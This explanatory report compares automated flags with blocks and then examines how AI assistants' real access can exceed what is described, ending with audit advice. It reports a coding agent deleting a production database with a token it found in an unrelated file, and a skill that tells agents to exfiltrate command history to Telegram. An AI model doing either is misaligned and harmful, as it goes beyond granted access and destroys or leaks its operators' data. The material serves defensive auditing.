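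A flag can turn into a block when another system acts on it automatically. GitHub's secret scanning searches code for credentials such as passwords, tokens and keys. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) announced that when the scanner finds a key for the email service Resend in a public repository, GitHub will forward it to Resend, which may revoke the key or notify the customer's administrators. According to GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot*, companies that receive such reports can also quarantine the exposed credential.

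GitHub's scanner only reports an exposed key to the company that issued it. But if that company revokes reported keys without further checks, every program using the key stops working, perhaps including the one that sends a shop's order confirmations. Revoking is usually right, since anyone could have copied the key from a public page. Still, an engineer who makes the scanner more sensitive may break other companies' services without knowing it. To find out what a flag does, someone has to trace it to every system that receives it.

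### When each choice costs least

A simple rule shows when to allow, flag or block an item. Let *p* be the chance that the item is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful item passes, *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, *r* the cost of a review, and *q* the share of harmful items that reviewers catch. The expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | *pL* |
| Flag | *r* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* |
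| Block | (1 − *p*)*B* |

Flagging is cheaper than allowing when

*p* > *r* / (*qL*),

and blocking is cheaper than flagging when

*p* > (*B* − *r*) / (*B* + (1 − *q*)*L*).

Take some invented costs: *L* = 1,000, *B* = 20 and *r* = 1. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful items, flagging is the best choice for any item with a chance of harm between about 0.1% and 16%. If they catch only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it is best only between about 0.7% and 2.1%. For the payment with a 5% chance of fraud, the costs are:

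| | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 50 | 50 |
| Flag | 6 | 44.2 |
| Block | 19 | 19 |

The bank should flag this payment if its reviewers are careful and block it if they aren't, although the payment and the score are the same. With very poor reviewers, flagging is never the cheapest choice. The range in which it is best disappears when

*q* = *r*(*B* + *L*) / (*BL*),

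which is 5.1% with these costs. Below that catch rate, the bank should skip the review, block everything with more than about a 2% chance of fraud and allow the rest.

The rule assumes that reviewers never reject harmless items, but real reviewers sometimes do, which makes flagging less attractive. If the careful reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of harmless payments, flagging would be best between about 0.2% and 15%. If reviewers rejected everything the assistant flagged, flagging would have the same effect as blocking, with the added cost of a review. The rule also assumes that review happens before any harm occurs and that the delay causes no loss.

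The hardest number to get right is *p*, the probability that a payment is fraudulent. A model's estimate of 5% may be badly wrong, so the bank should check whether about one in twenty payments with that score turned out to be fraudulent. This check doesn't work for blocked payments, because a payment that never went out usually leaves no evidence of whether it was fraudulent. The bank therefore learns least about the assistant's errors when the assistant uses its greatest power, which is to block. One remedy is to send a small random sample of the payments it would have blocked to careful reviewers instead.

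### A near-block in two hospitals

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that compared something close to a flag with something close to a block. The trial concerned clinicians who ordered both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The usual practice was for a pharmacist to phone and warn the clinician, and the trial compared this with having the ordering software block the order for the second drug.

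A clinician could get around the refusal by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. The trial began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to the new alert or the usual phone call. Success meant that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

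| | Near-block | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57% | 13.5% |
| Patients with delayed or missed treatment linked to the alert | 4 | Not reported |

The near-block changed far more orders, though its effect declined steadily after the first three months. It also delayed or prevented treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the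 control group was ethical.

The trial doesn't show that the near-block did more harm than good. It measured how often each approach changed an order and found a few cases of *B* from the decision rule, but it didn't measure how many bleeds the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar say that would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. Four patients out of the 52 in the alert group is also too few for a reliable rate.

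The trial does show that a block can go wrong even when the rule behind it is medically sound. The software recognised the combination of drugs but could not identify which patients urgently needed both. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommended using such alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, and gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A block suits this case well because the chance of harm is high and a wrong block would do little harm, since hardly any pregnant patient should get the drug.

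### Leaked secrets on GitHub

GitHub uses both a flag and a block to catch secrets in code. Secret scanning sends an alert when it finds a secret in code that is already on GitHub. Push protection checks code as a developer uploads it and refuses the upload if it finds a secret. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) explains that the developer can then remove the secret or, if they think it is safe to publish, bypass the block. GitHub began turning push protection on by default for public repositories in early 2024.

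The two costs here are very unequal. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) estimated that the feature had prevented 17,000 potential leaks in about a year and saved more than 95,000 hours of revoking and replacing secrets. That is about 5.6 hours for each leak, without counting anything a thief might do. A mistaken block that the developer can bypass might cost two minutes. On those figures, blocking is cheaper than allowing whenever the chance of a real secret exceeds

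2 / (2 + 336) ≈ 0.6%.

GitHub's scanner is well above that. In an academic comparison that GitHub cites, 75% of its findings were real secrets, compared with 46% for the next best tool. If cost were the only consideration, GitHub could justify blocking on much weaker evidence.

It has been more cautious, choosing secrets that are easy to identify with few false positives, so that developers trust the warnings. This is probably wise, because frequent wrong blocks would cause approval fatigue, and developers would then approve some real leaks.

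GitHub uses AI to find passwords, which are harder to recognise than keys with a fixed format, and sends out the results as alerts. *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes how GitHub added a language model that checks how the code uses a suspected secret, for example whether it passes the value to a login request. In a test on alerts that customers had confirmed as false, the model removed 75.76%. GitHub says that detection stayed strong but gives no figure for real secrets that the model dismissed.

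Someone also has to deal with each alert. When GitHub first scanned its own 15,000 repositories, it found more than 20,000 secrets. Five repositories accounted for about 18,000 of them, all inactive, and staff closed those within days. The remaining 2,000 or so took much more work, because someone had to find out whether each secret still worked, what it gave access to and who could replace it. The whole clean-up took nine months, even though GitHub makes the scanner. GitHub had begun by turning on push protection everywhere, so that new secrets could not pile up faster than staff cleared the old ones.

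Many organisations leave exposed secrets working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem and has an interest in making it look serious, but testing whether an old key still works is fairly objective. Any warnings the owners received had not led them to revoke those secrets.

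GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code changes made with Claude Code contained secrets 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public changes, though a developer still decided to publish each change. A longer queue of alerts makes each review slower and probably less careful, which favours blocking secrets at upload.

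### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Social networks and online marketplaces block on a far larger scale. In about two years under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

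The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' own reports and found that they had fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The differences between services are enormous:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
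| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are better than TikTok's, or that it rejects more valid appeals. The services also define complaints differently. YouTube issued about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, which may have discouraged some users with valid complaints from filing them.

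None of these figures is an error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 200 of the removals, and the platform reverses 80. The reversal rate is 40%, but the known mistakes are 0.8% of all removals. The true error rate could be close to 0.8% or far higher, because nobody has rechecked the other 9,800. Neither the Commission's total nor Maynard's separates automated decisions from human ones, so neither shows which kind is more often wrong.

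Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. There was about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in that half-year went against the platform, but could not tell whether this was because the disputed cases were stronger or because the platforms reviewed their own decisions too leniently.

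A third possible explanation is missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the largest sets of these disputes, with more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform did not supply the disputed content and the user won by default. When the centre could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. If the platforms' reports count defaults as losses, much of the 85.5% comes from defaults.

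The reviewed cases contain mistakes in both directions:

| What the platform had done | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These are only the disputes that somebody chose to pursue, so they are weak evidence about routine decisions. They do suggest that moving the threshold would not solve the platforms' problem, because reducing both wrongful removals and the number of posts wrongly left up takes better judgement. Blocking less would reduce wrongful removals but leave up more of the posts in the first row, such as those reported for hate speech, where Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform 70% of the time.

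### When a score is legally a decision

A company that produces scores can say that somebody else makes the decisions. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients decided whom to lend to.

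Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether a credit score is such a decision or only a step towards one.

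The CJEU ruled that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in the law that would leave applicants without an explanation if only the lender was treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at it.

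A score of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

The ruling means that adding a human reviewer may not be enough for a bank whose assistant flags loan applications. If staff refuse nearly everyone the assistant flags, the flag may in effect be the decision. Banks can check this by recording how often reviewers overrule the score and, much as Anthropic did with commands, by planting a few applications with deliberately wrong scores.

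It is still unclear how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, pointed out that the court took its account of how banks behave from the German court. A score that leads to refusal 60% of the time might or might not be enough. Article 22 also protects only people, so it doesn't apply to a scan of a company's code or to most payments between firms.

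Platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act depend on what happens to the user's content or account. The European Commission explains that platforms must give clear and specific reasons when they remove content or restrict an account. They must also tell the user how to contest the decision. Users can do this through the platform, an out-of-court body or the courts, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The out-of-court bodies' rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith. A briefing by the law firm RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), warns that platforms that fall short could be fined up to 6% of global revenue.

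Users can challenge decisions such as "shadow bans", in which a platform makes someone's posts harder to find. A flag that only places a post in a moderator's queue probably triggers none of these duties, because nothing has happened to the post. If the flag also pushes the post down other users' feeds while it waits for review, the platform has restricted the post and owes its author an explanation.

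### Fast harm and slow appeals

Blocking is the better choice when the harm would be over before a reviewer could act. GitHub says that thieves typically exploit exposed secrets within seconds, so an alert that someone reads the next morning comes too late. If a share *d* of the loss occurs before review, the decision rule can account for the delay by assuming that reviewers prevent only *q*(1 − *d*) of the loss. With the invented costs, if careful reviewers catch 90% of harmful items but 80% of the loss has already happened, their effective catch rate is 18%. The threshold for blocking then falls from 16% to about 2.3%.

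Push protection also makes a block less disruptive by letting the person it stops override it. That works because a developer who leaks a secret is usually harmed by the leak, and often knows whether the value is real or only test data. A bank can't offer the same override to someone it suspects of fraud. When the blocked person may be the one causing the harm, someone else has to control the override, and a mistaken block lasts until that person reviews it.

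The case for flagging is strongest when mistakes affect people who can't easily appeal. Losing a social media account can cut someone off from friends or income. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms seldom supplied the content. Its decisions took 65 days on average across all disputes. Its forms were available in seven languages, so a user in Romania who spoke only Romanian would have needed help to complain.

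A wrong block harms people in that position much more than it harms a developer who can click past it. If *B* is 200 instead of 20, blocking becomes the best choice only above 66% with careful reviewers, and above about 19% with reviewers who catch 13.6%. The threshold at which flagging beats allowing stays the same because it doesn't depend on *B*, so the items that are no longer blocked go to reviewers instead of being allowed automatically.

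Companies can underestimate the harm done by wrong blocks if they judge it by the number of complaints. That number leaves out people who have lost their account, don't know they can appeal or can't use the form. A low appeal rate may mean that few blocks were wrong, or that the people blocked had no practical way to object. Checking a random sample of blocks would help companies tell which explanation is right.

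Sometimes harm happens quickly, but appealing a mistaken block is slow. A bank has to act fast to stop a transfer to a thief, but a customer whose account it freezes by mistake may be unable to pay the rent. The bank could instead hold only the suspicious transfer, leave the rest of the account working, and have someone phone the customer the same day. The assistant would then need a tool that holds one payment for a few hours, but not one that freezes an account.

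## When the public description and the technical access differ

A bank might announce that its assistant can hold a suspicious payment but can't freeze an account. Its customers never see the assistant's tools or credentials, so they have to rely on the announcement. Most people who connect an assistant to their mailbox also have to rely on a description, which may be out of date, incomplete or wrong.

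### Five accounts of what an assistant can do

Someone who wants to know whether an assistant can send email can look in five places. The answers often differ because different people write them at different times.

| Account | Where it comes from | Does the mail service enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing or help text | The assistant's maker writes it | No |
| Consent screen | The mail service builds it from the scopes the assistant requests | It enforces the scopes, not the wording |
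| Tool list | Whoever runs the connector's server writes it | No, though that server can refuse calls to anything else |
| The token's scopes | The mail service records what the user approved | Yes, on every call |
| The assistant's own answer | The model generates it | No |

The scopes set the outer limit on what the assistant can do, but the tool list is a better guide to what it does from day to day, since a token can allow sending even if none of the tools send anything. The scopes matter more for judging what the assistant could do after an update, or what a thief could do with the token.

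The assistant's own answer is the least reliable of the five. The model isn't normally given its access token, so it answers from the tool descriptions, the developer's instructions and its training, which may include old help pages. If it says it can send mail, the user can check by looking for the tool, but its saying that it can't is very weak evidence, because it may overlook what a shell would let it do.

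### Claude's Gmail connector

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Gmail connector let Claude search mail and save drafts, but the user had to send each one from Gmail. O'Callaghan's *Claude Gmail integration*, a guide from a company that sells its own email assistant, reports that people were confused at the time because Google's consent screen mentioned permission to send email, while Anthropic explained that it had not switched sending on. Both statements were correct, since Google was describing what the token allowed and Anthropic was describing what the product did. Only Anthropic's decision prevented Claude from sending email, and Anthropic could reverse it.

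In August, Claude gained the ability to send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, asking for approval first by default. Powerdrill's *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026) dates the announcement to the 18th, and Android Authority (2026) reported it the next morning. Users can turn the approval step off, as Schoon pointed out in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members can turn it off.

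Anthropic doesn't say on its help page whether people who connected Gmail when Claude could only draft emails had to consent again before it could send them. Its *Release notes* (2026), which run to 1 September, have no entry for the change. Most users probably saw no new consent screen, because the scope for saving drafts already covered sending. Anyone who uses the newer tool for creating mail filters should have had to approve its separate settings scope.

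The Microsoft 365 connector, which had only let Claude search and read, gained similar powers on 7 July. The change was hard to miss because an administrator had to consent to a larger set of permissions and then enable the new drafting and sending tools for the organisation before anyone could use them. Gmail users had in effect consented months earlier to a power that Anthropic was telling them Claude did not use.

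In late 2026, three of Anthropic's own pages still disagree about the Gmail connector:

| Anthropic page | Can Claude save drafts? | Can Claude send? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation page | No | No |
| Connector directory | Yes, with create_draft | Yes, with send_message, reply and forward |
| Help page | Yes | Yes, with approval by default |

On the documentation page, Anthropic calls the connector read-only and says Claude can't create, send or modify emails. That is almost certainly out of date, since Claude could already save drafts before August. The page may describe a more limited version for some customers, but Anthropic doesn't mention one there. Anthropic's help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, matches the directory and press coverage such as Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*.

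The two pages that agree about sending still leave out different things. The directory entry, Anthropic's *Gmail*, lists 24 tools, including ones that move messages to the trash, mark them as spam and create filters. The help page mentions none of these for Gmail. Omitting filters matters because a filter keeps sorting new mail long after the conversation that created it, and a bad one could hide a client's messages for months. The directory's one-line summary covers drafting, summarising and searching but not sending, although the summary that Powerdrill quoted in August included sending replies.

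The description and the access can differ partly because the company writing the help text may not control the tools. Powerdrill found the connector labelled as made by Google, and Anthropic warns in the directory that it can't verify that developers' tools will work as intended or stay the same. Drag found no send tool in Google's public documentation as late as October, two months after Claude had begun to send. Either the documentation was out of date, or Claude was using tools that Google had not yet documented publicly.

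Users can check what Claude's token allows in their Google account, which lists connected apps. They can remove the connection there or in Claude's settings. Removing it at Google is surer, because Google issued the token and can refuse it from then on.

### A token for custom domains

Google's consent screen at least warned Gmail users about access that Claude had but wasn't using. At the software company PocketOS, nobody knew the extra access existed.

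PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that the company's customers relied on. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, which took nine seconds. To do this, it used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but it could also delete volumes.

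Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the central facts, printing the same command and acknowledging that the token had access to the whole account. This is good evidence, since Railway had good reason to dispute it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. In the meantime, PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

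The two sides disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. But these limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. Changing a live service's domains presumably takes a token that works in production, and that token might also have been able to delete the database. Crane proposes letting customers limit tokens by operation, which would address the cause more directly.

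Several other descriptions were wrong or incomplete on the same day. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production environments. After the deletion, Railway's interface made the backups look unavailable, although Railway kept copies elsewhere. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this is weak evidence of the cause, but it illustrates how little an agent may know about what its actions can affect.

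Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now also delays deleting the backups. This is sensible because the delays work whether or not anyone has understood what the token allows.

### Apps and skills that ask for too much

Software requested more access than it needed long before language models. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin et al., 2011) examined 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they did not use. Many of the developers seemed to be trying to follow least privilege but went wrong because Google's documentation didn't make clear which permission each function required. Crane made much the same mistake with the domain token.

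In the Microsoft 365 ecosystem, it can be hard even to find out what permissions an app requests. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected more than 8,000 apps but could match a description with a list of permissions for only 1,069. When they tried to install a Wikipedia app in three ways, only the Teams store showed any permissions beforehand. Secrecy doesn't explain all the unmatched apps, though. Some request no permissions, and many failed to install in the researchers' test account.

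They then sorted the 1,069 apps into 24 groups by purpose and looked for apps whose permissions were unusual within their group. Three detection methods all flagged 139 apps, or 13%, as unusual. Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, could edit the calendar of every user in an organisation and change users' mailbox settings. The project management app monday.com requested permission to change how every user in the organisation signs in. Neither app's purpose obviously requires such access.

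An app's permissions can be unusual without being excessive. Brochesia, an app for on-site technical support, stood out because all its permissions were limited to a single team, which is good practice and rare. Conversely, two notification apps that could read Teams conversations looked normal because other notification apps could too. Longo and colleagues checked eight of the unusual apps by hand and count six as having excessive or hard-to-justify permissions, but their descriptions of the apps support only about four. The 13% are best read as apps worth checking. The researchers also examined only which permissions the apps requested, not how the apps used them.

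Agent skills raise a similar but more complicated problem. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent to do a particular job. One called deep-work is described as recording periods of concentrated work on the user's machine and charting them. Its instructions also tell the agent to collect network settings and the computer's command history, and to send data to an outside Telegram account.

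In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched public marketplaces for skills of this kind. Their system maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, generates requests a user might make, and runs the skill in an isolated environment. It then removes a suspicious action and runs the same request again. The action counts as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it, or if the task works just as well without it.

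Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) contained at least one such action. The researchers checked a sample of 300 by hand and confirmed about 94%. In 84% of the over-privileged skills, the excess was in the written instructions, so a user could in principle have found it by reading the skill before installing it. The standard is strict, since a harmless extra step can count as over-privileged if the task doesn't need it. The figure also counts unused and popular skills equally, so it doesn't show how often users run into the problem.

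### When a tool's description doesn't match its code

A model chooses tools by their descriptions and can't normally see the code behind them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the two. Let *F* be the functions that a description claims and *F*′ the functions that the code performs, and let *E* and *E*′ be the claimed and actual side effects. The tool is inconsistent if

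*F*′ ≠ *F* or *E*′ ⊈ *E*.

The functions must match exactly, while a tool may have fewer side effects than its description claims but not more.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers questioned the language model that made the comparisons. They tested it on 400 real tools that they had checked by hand. When asked whether the description and code matched, the model found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. When asked to look for a mismatch, it found them all but raised many false alarms. The final system asks both questions and has the model settle any disagreement. It found 97% of the inconsistent tools, and 96% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent. A company that has a model check its tools should probably ask both questions too.

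Among 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers, 1,907 (9.9%) were inconsistent, and 35% of servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The problem is concentrated, with 183 servers accounting for 60% of the cases.

Most of these cases did not involve hidden capabilities. In the most common type (35%), the description promised something the code didn't do, which usually just makes a task fail. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in about a quarter of the cases (roughly 470 tools). One tool offered to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another saved a program to a file and also made the file executable.

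A tool can be dangerous if its description promises a safety step that its code omits. One tool's description said the user would have to approve each order before it went to a trading exchange, but the code submitted orders immediately. A host that relied on the description might leave out its own confirmation prompt, and orders would then go through without the user's approval.

### Labels that are only hints

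The readOnlyHint label, which hosts can use to decide when to ask for approval, is one of several in MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives four that describe a tool's behaviour, each with a default for tools that leave it out:

| Label | What it indicates if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
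| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

These defaults are cautious, so the danger comes from a label that is present and wrong.

Nothing in the protocol prevents a tool's label from differing from what its code does. The server's developer writes the label, the code runs on the server, and the host sees only the results. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even an honest developer's label can be wrong, because many of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found look like ordinary neglect, such as changing the code and forgetting to update the description.

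Labels can still be useful if a host lets them add restrictions but not remove them. If a tool is labeled "destructive", the host can ask the user before running it, and the only harm from a false label is an unnecessary question. If a tool is labeled "read-only", the host should skip the question only when something else supports the claim, such as a read-only token for a mail service. The service would then refuse a change even if the label were false.

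### What developers disclose

Better descriptions would help only if developers published them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 widely used agents disclose. It lists no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, which cover matters such as guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, where 66% of the entries were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries.

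Only eight of the 30 agents had documented limits on what their tools could do. Nine had a documented sandbox, and nine had no documented guardrails of any kind. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so some agents may have safeguards that were never published. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies replied with substantive comments.

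A documented safeguard can also have exceptions. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run without it. A customer who read only about the default would wrongly expect those agents to always wait for approval.

The current edition of the AI Agent Index only includes information through the end of 2025, so it predates changes such as Claude's new ability to send email.

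### Auditing an assistant

If a firm has told its staff that their assistant "only drafts", an audit to check this should start with the credentials the assistant can reach, including any that nobody meant it to use. Tokens turn up in settings files, saved browser sessions and old project folders. For each one, someone should look up the scopes in the service's documentation rather than rely on the token's name, which may not reflect everything the token allows, as with PocketOS's token "for domains".

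The tool list comes next and is taken from the running system instead of the help page. General tools such as a shell or a browser need their own entry.

The firm can then work out what all this allows together. If tool *i* reaches the actions *Rᵢ* and its credential authorises *Aᵢ*, an assistant with only specific tools can perform

⋃ (*Rᵢ* ∩ *Aᵢ*), taken over every tool *i*,

apart from anything that a gate stops. With a shell that can reach the network, the answer becomes the much larger

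⋃ *A*(*k*), taken over every credential *k* that the shell can read.

A gate in the host may no longer help in that case, because it checks the shell command and not what the command does at the other end. For this firm, the list might look like this:

| Credential | Intended use | What it allows | Tool that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail token with gmail.compose | Saving drafts | Saving drafts and sending | create_draft |
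| Read-only database login | Sales reports | Reading every customer's record | run_report |
| Hosting token in an old settings file | Changing web addresses | Everything in the hosting account | None |

With only the two tools in the last column, the assistant can save drafts and run reports, so the claim that it only drafts is nearly true. If someone adds a shell that can read all three credentials, the assistant can also delete the website and email the customer records to a stranger, even though nothing in the first three columns has changed.

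The calculation may contain mistakes, so the firm should test it by trying a forbidden action. It can set up a test mailbox with no real contacts, connect the assistant with its usual settings, and ask it to send a message to a second test address. It should also try to send a message directly with the same token, without the model. The two results together show where the limit is:

| The assistant, when asked to send | A direct call with the same token | What this means |
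|---|---|---|
| Doesn't send | Gmail refuses | The credential enforces the limit |
| Doesn't send | The message goes out | Only the model, the tool list or a gate prevents sending |
| Sends | The message goes out | Nothing prevents sending |
| Sends | Gmail refuses | The assistant is using another credential, which someone needs to find |

Testing an assistant by asking it to perform an action takes several attempts, because a model that declines once may comply the next time. Calling Gmail directly with the assistant's access token is more dependable, because Gmail applies the same rule to every call. Customers of a hosted assistant such as Claude usually can't get this token, but they can still ask the assistant to perform the action and check the permissions listed in their Google account.

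For anything that deletes data, the firm should also test whether deletions can be undone. It should delete a test record through the API, since PocketOS's 48-hour recovery window existed only in the dashboard, and then restore the record from a backup to confirm that the backup works.

The firm should repeat the audit whenever it adds a connector, the assistant's maker announces new functions, or an administrator changes the approval settings, since any of these can make the results out of date. It can't rely on announcements alone, because Gmail sending had no release note. A simple program can save the tool list every day, compare it with the previous one, and keep any new tool switched off until someone has looked at it. Some products already support part of this. Since May 2026, for example, administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to choose which of a connector's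 tools each group of staff can use. A company can therefore leave out send_message, although the Gmail token may still allow sending.
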